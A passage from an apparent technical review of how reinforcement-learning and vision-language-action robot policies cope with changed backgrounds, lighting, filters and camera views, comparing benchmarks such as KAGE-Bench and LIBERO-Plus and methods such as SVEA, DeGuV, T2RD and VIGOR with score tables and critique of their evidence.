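| SVEA | 510 | 353 | 814 |
| SGQN | 599 | 710 | 870 |
| SMG | 764 | 910 | 955 |
| ACO-MoE | 845 | 490 | 971 |

ACO-MoE leads on two tasks but scores barely half as much as SMG on Finger spin. SODA's 406 on Walker stand is far below the 771 that Hansen and Wang reported for it on the same test. Because scores for the same method can differ this much between papers, a difference of 50 or 100 points between scores from different papers means little.

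A high score with video backgrounds doesn't guarantee robustness to other visual changes. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) retested eight earlier methods under seven kinds of change, including new colours, lighting and camera positions. With video over the whole background, TD-MPC2 kept a normalised score of about 0.05, while SimGRL, which trains on images with other pictures blended in, kept about 0.79. But on Cheetah run, averaged over all seven changes, SimGRL scored 206 and TD-MPC2 scored 318. On four robot-arm tasks where several visual factors changed together, each averaged 40, compared with 132 for Park and colleagues' own method.

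TD-MPC2 chooses actions by predicting several steps ahead with a learned model. Park and colleagues argue that this makes it especially fragile, because a background that distorts the encoding of the first image also distorts every prediction after it.

### How small a change is enough

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that varies the camera position, object colours and background in six dm_control tasks without changing the physics. The backgrounds come from up to 60 videos. Researchers can adjust the size of each change and either keep it fixed during an episode or vary it smoothly.

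In one experiment, they trained policies on the plain scenes and then blended a video into the original background:

$$\text{background} = \beta \times \text{video} + (1-\beta) \times \text{original}$$

The best methods lost half their score at a $\beta$ below 0.1, when the background video was still faint, but a colour change had to reach 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 to have the same effect. Freezing the video on one frame made no difference, so movement in the background was not the main problem.

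As the number of background videos used in training rose, scores on those videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off. Training with playing videos worked better than training with still frames, perhaps because the agent saw a different background at every step.

Combining distractions did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Stone and colleagues trained and tested QT-Opt, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with slight camera movement, slight colour changes and four videos. Separately, these left 80%, 97% and 87% of the original score, respectively. Together they left 42%, compared with about 68% if the effects were independent. With twice the camera movement, colour change and number of videos, the average return was 103, barely above that of an agent whose camera pointed the wrong way.

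Stone and colleagues kept the floor visible in the walking tasks because the camera follows the robot, so the floor's movement helps show the robot's speed. The hardest test in the DMControl Generalization Benchmark covers the floor with video, so part of the loss on Walker walk may be unavoidable. The missing floor doesn't explain the equally heavy loss on the cart-pole, which can be controlled without seeing the floor.

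### One visual factor at a time

When a test changes the colours, camera and background together, we can't tell which change caused a low score. In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues therefore compare pairs of training and test conditions that differ in only one visual factor.

The game is a side-scrolling platformer. At each of 500 time steps, the policy receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses any combination of left, right and jump. The reward at each step is

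$$r = 0.2 \times (\text{new ground covered}) - 0.1 - 10\,[\text{jump}] - 5\,[\text{no horizontal movement}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect run covers about 500 units of distance, and an episode counts as a success at 490. The best policies have a return of about −10, which corresponds to roughly six jumps.

Of the 34 pairs, ten change the background, nine apply a filter to the whole image, six add distracting figures, five change the agent's appearance, three add lights and one changes the colour of the platforms. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten policies with PPO and a standard convolutional network, for 25 million steps each. The game alone runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training is far slower, and each run took about an hour and a half.

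### A change of picture is a change of policy

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that changing the picture is exactly equivalent to changing the policy's average response to each hidden state, taken over the images that state can produce.

A simplified version of the game, in which the way ahead is either clear or blocked by a step, illustrates the theorem. The agent must jump over six steps per episode. In training, each of these two states has one fixed appearance. The policy runs when the way is clear and jumps with probability 0.9 when it is blocked.

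Now suppose a flickering filter makes each image bright with probability 1/3 and dark otherwise. The policy still runs when the way is clear, but at a step it jumps with probability 0.9 if the image is bright and never jumps if it is dark. Its probability of jumping at a step is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 0.3$$

The flicker therefore lowers performance exactly as much as reducing the policy's probability of jumping from 0.9 to 0.3 in the original game. With a jump probability of $p$, the agent waits an average of $(1-p)/p$ time steps at each obstacle. Over an episode, this adds up to 0.7 time steps in training and 14 with the flicker. If the agent loses one unit of distance for each time step it waits, the average distance falls from about 499 to 486. The agent still covers 97% of the distance it did in training, but it typically falls short of the 490 needed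 for success.

The theorem also covers distance, success and any other measure that depends only on states and actions. When the picture stays the same for a whole episode, as KAGE-Bench's noise backgrounds do, the theorem should be applied to each background separately and the results then averaged. For example, if a third of episodes were bright throughout and the rest dark, the agent would usually succeed in the bright ones and get stuck at the first step in the dark ones. A policy that jumped with probability 0.3 in every episode would behave very differently.

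For any test that changes only the picture, the theorem rules out changed physics or rewards as the cause of a drop in performance, but it doesn't predict how large the drop will be. KAGE-Bench can trace a failure to one factor because it keeps the other factors fixed.

### Which changes did most harm

The table gives average success rates for each group of pairs and the average loss in distance covered.

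| What changes | Pairs | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions | Distance lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Lighting | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

Most training success rates below 1 come from runs that never learned the game. For example, several pairs have a training success rate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

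The results behind the background average of 0.42 are sharply split. The next table lists the seven pairs in which the agent is a simple shape or has the default look, then three that repeat a background change with the agent drawn as a skeleton.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
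| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Black (skeleton) | Purple | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| One image (skeleton) | Another image | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Three images (skeleton) | Another image | 0.97 | 0.98 |

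Policies trained on a black background averaged 0.03 on new backgrounds, and the others averaged 0.83. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the use of black in half the pairs. Policies trained with three images had no measurable loss.

Training with the same background image throughout was nearly enough for the policy to handle unseen backgrounds. A photograph contains many colours and edges, and by default it scrolls as the agent moves, so the policy sees the agent against varied surroundings. A black background lacks this variety, and its zero-valued pixels don't train the weights they multiply. Both differences may contribute to the result, but nobody has tested them separately.

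Some of the damage shows up in the return but not in the success rate. When one image replaced another, the success rate fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but the return fell from −28 to −198. The distance covered barely changed, so most of the drop in return probably came from about a dozen unnecessary jumps.

### Filters, lights and lookalikes

Image filters were the most harmful group. Rotating every colour to its opposite lowered the success rate from 0.86 to 0.01, and removing colour lowered it from 1.00 to 0.02. Rotating the colours removes almost no information, because the rotation can be reversed, so that failure is a defect of the policy. It is less clear whether failure under the most extreme filters also reflects a defect. Raising the contrast 128-fold destroys information by turning most pixels fully on or off, and no one trained a policy under that filter to find out what score is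 possible. Merging pixels into blocks three wide, a milder loss of detail, lowered the success rate from 0.67 to 0.44.

Changing the lighting was almost as harmful. With four coloured lights in the scene, the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.04. Two settings varied the brightness of a light and how quickly it faded with distance, and the success rate was 0.22 in both.

The effect of distracting figures depended on their position and appearance. Characters standing at fixed places in the level had essentially no effect, even with 27 different designs. Similar characters that followed the camera lowered the success rate from 0.70 to 0.48 in one pair and from 0.90 to 0.77 in another. Seven moving shapes with the same form and colour as the agent lowered it from 0.75 to 0.06. The policy presumably couldn't distinguish the agent from these shapes. It receives only one image at a time, so it can't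 identify the agent by which shape responds to its actions.

### Moving without finishing

Without colour, the agent travelled 436 units on average, compared with 499 in training, but almost never reached 490. When colours changed randomly, the average distance rose slightly, from 407 in training to 421, while the success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The 407 average included runs that had failed to learn, and random colours may have got those stationary policies moving.

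The success threshold of 490 is close to the maximum, which helps explain these results. An agent can lose 2% of its time and still succeed, but losing 3% counts as failure. The success rate therefore exaggerates small problems, and the distance covered understates them.

The success rate can also make a poor policy look good. A policy that always presses right and jump succeeds 59% of the time, which is better than the average trained policy on new backgrounds and far better than the average with filters. But the penalty for constant jumping lowers its return to about −5,000, compared with an average of −936 for the trained policies on new backgrounds.

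### Changing the training images

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested methods that alter the training images, on eight of the hardest pairs. One version of PPO covered random rectangles of each image with random colours. It reached a success rate of 1.00 in all eight training conditions and did better than ordinary PPO in seven of the eight tests, but large gaps between training and test performance remained. The success rate rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four lights and only from 0.01 to 0.03 with opposite colours. For the change from black to noise, the return improved from −1,979 to −304. When the platforms changed from cyan to red, the success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for ordinary PPO.

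Methods that shift, crop or resize the image failed to learn the game. CURL, DrQ, SVEA and PPO with random cropping and resizing all had success rates of about 0.01, even in training. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the importance of exact positions. The policy must judge its distance to an edge to time a jump, and a random crop changes that distance on the screen or removes the agent from the picture.

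The two versions of PPO differed only in the alteration, so comparing them supports this explanation well. The explanation has weaker support for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which also use a different kind of learning algorithm. In the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, random cropping was essential, raising SAC's average return without distractions from 265 to 836. Whether an alteration helps therefore depends on whether it changes the right action.

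### Limits of KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench covers a single game with simple, stylised graphics. Its designers chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of PPO policy, deliberately including both severe and mild failures. The group averages therefore describe these pairs and don't estimate how much a typical change would reduce performance. Platform colour has only one pair, which provides little evidence about platform colours in general. Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating the order of the groups as a universal ranking, since other methods may fail on different changes.

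The scoring is also generous. The score for each measure in a run is the best value it reached at any point during training, taken separately for the training and test conditions. Someone deploying a policy in a new place can't choose the version that will do best there. The success rate and return reported for a pair may also come from different points in training, so no single policy necessarily achieved both. The good results, such as 0.85 from one image to another, are therefore somewhat optimistic, but the near-zero results are more convincing because even the best version of those policies failed under the test conditions.

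### New scenery in a driving game

A policy might avoid the background if it could look at only a few parts of the picture. This is the idea behind AttentionAgent, which Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe for the driving game CarRacing and a game about dodging fireballs. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Let the patches vote, through an attention mechanism, on which of them are most important.
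3. Discard the rest and choose the action from the winning patches alone, using a network with memory.

In CarRacing, the trained agent mostly selected patches along the edges of the road. It still drove well after small changes, such as different colours, bars at the sides of the screen or a red blob. It failed when a video replaced the grass. On a background of pure noise, it selected random patches of noise instead of the road.

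A new agent trained on the noise background learned to drive moderately well while still selecting only noise. It apparently located the road from the number of selected patches on each side. Limiting how much of the image a policy can use therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the relevant parts. The voting step must also work on the new background, and a busy picture contains many patches that can draw votes away from the road.

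Tang and Ha (2021) placed the AttentionNeuron layer, which accepts image patches in any order, in front of AttentionAgent. They trained this agent on the ordinary green background and tested it with four pictures in place of the grass. They compared it with NetRand alone and with NetRand combined with AttentionAgent. NetRand passes the image through a random convolution during training. The table gives the average score over 100 episodes.

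| Method | Training | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AttentionAgent | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| NetRand | 480 | 20 | 356 | 533 | −27 |
| NetRand with AttentionAgent | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

AttentionAgent had the best score in training but failed on every new background. NetRand alone never learned the game well, but it scored higher on Ukiyoe than in training, so its generalisation gap would be misleading by itself.

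Across the four new backgrounds, the AttentionNeuron version has the highest average score, 495, compared with 359 for NetRand with AttentionAgent. All of that advantage comes from KOF, where every other method failed. NetRand with AttentionAgent was clearly better on Mt. Fuji, and the two scored about the same on Ukiyoe. The paper reports how much scores varied between episodes but not between training runs, so repeating the training could change the ranking.

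Tang and Ha suspect that the AttentionNeuron layer learns to remove irrelevant information before AttentionAgent selects its patches. Part of the benefit could come more simply from how the layer processes its input. It computes its attention weights from differences between consecutive frames, which cancel any area of constant colour, and it rescales each patch, which reduces the effect of overall brightness. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

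None of the methods did well on the DS background. The AttentionNeuron version scored highest, at 171, but that was only about a fifth of its training score. The paper doesn't explain why this background is so much harder than the other three.

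## Training methods meant to withstand new backgrounds

When a policy is trained in front of only one wall, nothing in its training data shows that the wall is irrelevant. Most methods for handling new backgrounds address this by changing the training images while keeping the recorded actions and rewards the same. Newer methods also mask parts of the image, separate useful features from useless ones, or train the policy's internal predictions to stay the same when the image changes.

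### Random convolution and image overlay

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced the random convolution that NetRand applied in the CarRacing tests. It replaces each pixel's colour with a randomly weighted sum of the colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The weights are the same across the image, so objects keep their positions and rough outlines but change colour and texture. The method draws new weights at every training iteration and leaves the images unaltered 10% of the time, because learning from altered images alone is harder. An extra loss penalises differences between the network's internal features for the clean and altered versions of an image.

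In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained policies on a single level of CoinRun and then changed only the background. Over three runs, ordinary PPO succeeded every time with the training background but only 35% of the time with new ones. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation in training raised this to 43%. Random convolution raised it to 77%, or 78% with the extra loss.

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy was 40%, worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on brightness. Random convolution removed brightness as a reliable cue, and accuracy rose to 84%.

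Image overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced with SODA, blends each training image $o$ with a random photograph $p$:

$$\tau(o) = (1-\delta)\,o + \delta\,p$$

Usually $\delta = 0.5$, and the photographs come from Places, a collection of ten million pictures of scenes.

Both methods assume that the best action is the same before and after the alteration. Random crops broke this assumption in KAGE-Bench, and random convolution breaks it when the best action depends on colour. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 10 if it is red and 0 if it is green. After a random convolution, either button can be any colour. If nothing else in the picture reveals the original colour, the best estimate of the reward from an altered image is 5. Overlay preserves some of the colour but halves every contrast. An object that differs from the table by 0.1 in brightness now differs by 0.05, a difference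 that edges in the overlaid photograph can easily hide.

### SVEA: a clean target for clean and altered images

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, studied why strong alterations often disrupt reinforcement learning. In algorithms such as SAC, the critic $Q(o,a)$ learns to match a target that contains another estimate of future reward:

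$$q = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(o', a')$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the current image and action, $o'$ and $a'$ are the next ones, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Randomly altering $o'$ gives the same recorded step a different target each time. The policy also chooses $a'$ from the altered image, which adds more error.

Errors that don't average out are more serious. Suppose altering the next image shifts its estimated value by $b$ on average. The critic learns a value that is wrong by $\gamma b$, and this value enters the target for the step before, where the alteration adds another shift. The total error $e$ settles where

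$$e = \gamma(e + b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 99 times the original shift. In practice, $b$ changes as the critic learns from altered images, but the example shows why a small error in the target can grow large.

SVEA (Stabilized Q-Value Estimation under Augmentation) works as follows:

1. Compute the target $q$ from the clean next image.
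2. Make an altered copy $\tau(o)$ of the current image.
3. Train the critic to match the same target on both versions:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(o,a) - q\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\tau(o),a) - q\big)^2$$

4. Train the policy on clean images only. The policy uses the critic's encoder but doesn't change it, so its robustness comes from the critic's training.

The clean half of the loss addresses a second problem, which Hansen and colleagues call over-regularisation. If the critic trains only on altered images and can't fit them well, its estimates for clean images also become less accurate. In the button example, the clean half lets the critic keep learning values of 10 and 0 for clean images, even though its best estimate for altered ones is 5.

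The table shows the separate effects of the two changes on Walker walk. All versions except the last use random convolution. The returns are from the test with strong colour changes, and each is an average over five runs.

| Current images in the loss | Next image in the target | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clean and altered (SVEA) | Clean | 833 | 760 |
| Clean and altered | Altered | 872 | 605 |
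| Altered only | Clean | 596 | 569 |
| Altered only | Altered | 560 | 569 |
| Small shifts only (DrQ) | Small shifts only | 892 | 520 |

Including clean images affected training more than altering the target did. Altering the target barely changed the training return, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that altered targets alone disrupt learning. The test return was lower with altered targets (605 versus 760), but the standard deviation between runs was almost 150, so the difference could be partly chance.

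The benefit was larger when a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, replaced the convolutional encoder. With the transformer, DrQ scored 920 in training and 94 in the test on the same task, while SVEA scored 918 and 877. Hansen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube and tested it in 25 scenes with new backgrounds, colours, lighting and camera positions. With convolutional encoders, DrQ's success rate fell from 76% to 26%, and SVEA's fell from 72% to 48%.

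### A mask computed from depth

Repainting a wall changes its colour but not its distance from the camera. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, use this fact to decide which pixels to hide:

1. A small network receives the depth image and gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. The software multiplies the colour image by the mask, so a value of 0 removes a pixel completely.
3. The encoder and policy receive only the masked colour image.
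4. The critic's loss trains the mask network, so pixels survive if they help predict future reward.

Like SVEA, DeGuV trains the critic on both clean and altered images. It also uses a contrastive loss, which brings the encodings of a clean image and its altered version closer together and pushes those of images from different moments apart.

Pham and colleagues tested DeGuV on four simulated robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests policies under visual changes, with three runs per method. The test scenes change textures, colours and brightness. The baselines were DrQ-v2, CURL, SGQN, SVEA and MaDi, which computes its mask from the colour image. The table gives average returns on two of the tasks.

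| Task and method | Training scene | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift, SVEA | 234 | 119 | 13 | 12 |
| Lift, MaDi | 365 | 130 | 11 | 23 |
| Lift, DeGuV | 444 | 294 | 325 | 227 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole, SVEA | 423 | 366 | 127 | 123 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole, MaDi | 356 | 356 | 280 | 225 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole, DeGuV | 381 | 376 | 378 | 372 |

Across all four tasks, DeGuV kept 80% of its training return in the hard scenes. CURL, the best baseline by this measure, kept 34%.

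The masks behaved as intended in an example from the Lift task. DeGuV's mask left 16% of the image visible in both an easy and a hard scene, while MaDi's left 76% visible in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one. However, Pham and colleagues never tested DeGuV with only the depth mask removed. MaDi is the closest comparison, but it also lacks the contrastive loss, so how much the mask contributes is unknown.

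Depth images also don't show flat markings. In the robot tasks of Hansen and colleagues, a red mark on the table shows the goal. A mask network that takes only depth as input could preserve the mark only by leaving that part of the table visible in every image, which would also let through the table's new texture. Real depth images also contain noise and holes, which Pham and colleagues filter out when they demonstrate the Lift policy on a real robot. They don't report a success rate for that demonstration.

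### Separating task features from appearance

A mask can hide a wall, but it can't separate a robot's posture from the colour of its body, because the same pixels show both. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, make the separation inside the network. Their method, T2RD, encodes each image as 100 task numbers $\mu$ and 100 appearance numbers $\epsilon$. Three losses shape them, with a prime marking numbers from an altered image:

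1. The consistency loss makes $\mu'$ match $\mu$, since the alteration doesn't change the robot's posture.
2. The cross-reconstruction loss combines $\mu'$ with $\epsilon$ from the clean image and tries to rebuild the clean image's full encoding. Any appearance information in $\mu'$ would conflict with $\epsilon$.
3. The prediction loss uses $\mu'$ and the action to predict $\mu$ for the next clean image.

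SAC receives only $\mu$, and its own training also shapes the encoder. Wang and colleagues relate the combined objective to bisimulation metrics.

The prediction loss is meant to remove irrelevant things, such as the robot's shadow, that matching and rebuilding could leave in $\mu$. But a shadow follows the robot and is about as predictable from its actions as the legs are, so the loss does little to make the network discard it. On the peg-in-box task, removing the prediction loss lowered the average test return from 157 to about 146, while removing the consistency loss lowered it to about 120. Returns varied too much between the five runs to rank the losses with confidence.

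Wang and colleagues compared T2RD with nine baselines on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, using five tasks, three kinds of test and five runs. T2RD had the best score in nine of the 15 combinations of task and test. Averaged over the five tasks, it scored 924 with strong colours, 900 with a video sky and 703 with video everywhere. SGQN, which uses saliency maps to find the important pixels, had a higher average than T2RD in the last test (748), mainly because it did much better on Walker walk (739 against 444). Wang and colleagues plot returns in the training scene but don't tabulate them, so the generalisation gaps can't be calculated precisely.

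Some of T2RD's advantage comes from its training images. T2RD chooses between overlay and random convolution with equal probability, whereas SODA and SVEA used only overlay in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues also tested the baselines with both alterations. The table shows returns with video everywhere, and the "usual" column for T2RD gives results for a version that uses only overlay.

| Method | Finger spin, usual | Finger spin, both | Cart-pole swing-up, usual | Cart-pole swing-up, both |
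|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SODA | 302 | 522 | 429 | 481 |
| SVEA | 335 | 650 | 393 | 592 |
| SGQN | 822 | 746 | 544 | 596 |
| T2RD | 464 | 833 | 519 | 725 |

The published scores of T2RD and SVEA differ by 498 points on Finger spin and 332 on the cart-pole. Giving SVEA the same alterations as T2RD reduces these differences by 315 and 199 points, to 183 and 133. The remaining differences are better evidence than the published ones for the effect of the separation itself.

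T2RD assumes that appearance never matters to the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that navigates by ground texture, which the method could discard as appearance.

### Why rebuilding images favours the background

Some agents learn a world model that predicts changes in an internal state. DreamerV3 also trains a decoder to rebuild the image from that state, so the state must store enough detail to recover the picture. The usual reconstruction loss adds up the errors over all pixels:

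$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2$$

If the robot covers 2% of the image and every pixel has the same error, the background contributes 49 times as much to the training loss as the robot. When the internal state is too small to hold everything, training therefore favours encoding a changing background over encoding the robot. Potapov and colleagues saw the same effect with a drifting disturbance in sensor readings.

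When the background never changes, the decoder can store it in its own weights, so the internal state doesn't need to encode it. Reconstruction is therefore a less convincing explanation for failures after training in one plain scene. In tests by Park and colleagues, which used such scenes for training, DreamerV3 averaged 635 under visual changes, while TD-MPC2, which doesn't reconstruct images, averaged 599.

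Reconstructing pixels can still be a poor use of the network. When Wang and colleagues had T2RD reconstruct the clean image instead of its encoding, the return with video filling the whole background fell from 833 to 486 on Finger spin and from 725 to 653 on the cart-pole.

### VIGOR: consistent predictions in a world model

VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, trains TD-MPC2's predictions to stay the same when the picture changes:

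1. Take a batch of short recorded sequences and shift every image by a few pixels.
2. Blend a photograph into half of the starting images.
3. Encode the starting images and use the recorded actions to predict the internal state over the next few steps.
4. Train each prediction to match the encoding of the real later image, which has only a small shift.
5. Also bring the encodings of the same image with and without the photograph closer together.

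For one step, the loss in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \big\| d(z_t, a_t) - h(o_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $d$ predicts the next state, and $z_t$ is the encoding of the starting image, with or without a photograph. The photograph is no help in predicting $h(o_{t+1})$, so training pushes the model to ignore it.

Over ten runs, VIGOR averaged a score of 778 across six dm_control tasks and seven kinds of visual change. SRM, the best of eight baselines, averaged 752. It removes random bands of spatial frequencies from training images. SRM was also the best baseline on the robot-arm tasks, where it scored 92 and VIGOR scored 132. In the unchanged training scenes, VIGOR needed almost as little experience as TD-MPC2 to learn, but more computing time.

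Park and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives average test returns on two tasks from each benchmark.

| Version | dm_control | Robot arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Without the encoding loss (step 5) | 770 | 211 |
| Without the change to the prediction loss (step 4) | 734 | 111 |
| Without either | 627 | 79 |
| Small shifts only, no photographs | 690 | 113 |
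| Photographs in every sequence | 516 | 189 |

The prediction loss mattered most on the robot arm. Blending photographs into every sequence was better than using none on the robot arm but worse on dm_control. Blending them into half the sequences worked best on both, which agrees with the SVEA results, where the main benefit came from including clean images.

Park and colleagues also added VIGOR to DreamerV3. The decoder then has to rebuild the image without the photograph, even when the encoder receives the blended version, so storing the photograph no longer reduces the reconstruction error. The average return under visual changes rose from 635 to 768 on dm_control and from 64 to 98 on the robot arm, but the score for lifting a cube fell from 24 to 13, and training returns were lower on Cheetah run and door opening.

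VIGOR's robot-arm scores aren't comparable with DeGuV's, although both papers use tasks from RL-ViGen. On door opening, Pham and colleagues report scores of 465, 248 and 256 for SVEA in their easy, medium and hard scenes, while Park and colleagues report an average of 76 across their changed scenes. The test or training conditions must differ substantially to produce such different scores for the same method.

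### When the test resembles the training images

Overlay trains a policy with natural scenes, and the video tests use other natural scenes. The table gives Hansen and colleagues' scores, averaged over five tasks, as a check on how much this similarity helps.

| Method | Strong colours | Video sky |
|---|---:|---:|
| DrQ, small shifts only | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
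| SVEA with overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution and overlay worked equally well against new colours, but overlay was far better against videos. On both Walker tasks with a video sky, SVEA with random convolution scored below DrQ. The photographs used for overlay differ from the test videos, so the test isn't trivial, but a good score doesn't show that a policy can ignore any background.

Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness doesn't depend on the choice of alteration, because versions with overlay, random convolution and frequency masking all did well on average. Their results with video backgrounds contradict this. The version with random convolution handled new colours well, but its score dropped sharply with videos. In the hardest video test, even the version with overlay scored below SimGRL, which also trains with overlay.

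T2RD trains on both alterations, and its main tests use new colours and videos. DeGuV trains with overlays and random changes to colour and contrast, and its test scenes vary colour, brightness and texture. These tests therefore measure robustness to changes that partly resemble those in the training images.

On a version of the Distracting Control Suite that combined all its changes, including changes to the camera's view, SVEA with random convolution scored 42% higher than DrQ when the changes were small. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, which none of the training alterations imitated, every method they tested, including VIGOR, lost most of its reliability. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since certain rotations moved the cart-pole out of the picture.

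## Large pretrained robot policies under changed backgrounds and image noise

SVEA, VIGOR and similar methods train a network from scratch on one scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on web images and recordings of many robots, so its training data covers a wide variety of backgrounds before it is fine-tuned for a particular task. How much it retains from pretraining depends heavily on the fine-tuning.

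### Building and fine-tuning a VLA

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the robustness of ten policies, including OpenVLA, which has three main parts. An image encoder with 600 million parameters turns the camera picture into features. A small network converts these into the format of a language model's inputs, and Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, combines them with the written instruction. OpenVLA divides each dimension of the robot's movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as if it were a word. $\pi_0$ instead has a smaller second network, the action expert, which refines random numbers into continuous movements, much as a diffusion policy does.

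OpenVLA was first trained on more than 970,000 recorded trajectories from many kinds of robot. Users then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of their own tasks, often a few hundred recordings from one room. Pretraining should help with new backgrounds if the encoder's features for a bowl stay much the same on any table. But fine-tuning usually optimizes only for accurate actions, so it can strengthen the policy's reliance on any cue that works in that room.

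In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) show that fine-tuning can weaken a pretrained policy's ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned three pretrained policies on 2,000 demonstrations with a single object on the table, then tested them with one object on the table and an instruction naming another. In 20 trials per pair of objects, the policies often picked up the wrong object more than 75% of the time. Every training scene had contained only the object named in the instruction, so grasping whatever was there had always worked.

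### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues took the 40 simulated tasks of LIBERO, which several current policies solve more than 95% of the time, and changed one aspect at a time:

- Background: new textures for the walls, floor or tabletop, from a collection of 950.
- Noise: motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.
- Lighting: a different colour, direction, highlight strength or shadow setting.
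- Camera: the third-person camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot start: the arm's joints begin 0.1 to 0.5 radians from their usual angles.
- Language: a longer or less direct instruction.
- Layout: extra objects, or a new position for the target.

The table gives success rates in percent. OFT is a recipe for fine-tuning OpenVLA to output continuous movements. The "one camera" version lacks the wrist camera, and the "mixed" version was trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

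| Policy | Unchanged | Background | Noise | Lighting | Camera | Robot start | Language | Layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, mixed | 97.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
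| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
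| Average loss | – | 23 | 40 | 30 | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 |

On average, moving the camera did the most harm, followed by changing the robot's starting position and then adding noise, while a new background did the least. This order is only a rough guide, because the changes have no common scale. Moving the camera 75 degrees around the table produces a very different picture, whereas new paint leaves every object in the same place in the image. A new starting position also changes more than the input, because the arm has to move differently from there.

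Policies varied widely around these averages, losing between 3 and 65 points on new backgrounds. OpenVLA scored 25.3% on new backgrounds, while the one-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.5% with the same pretraining and the same single view. The difference must therefore come from the OFT recipe, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible.

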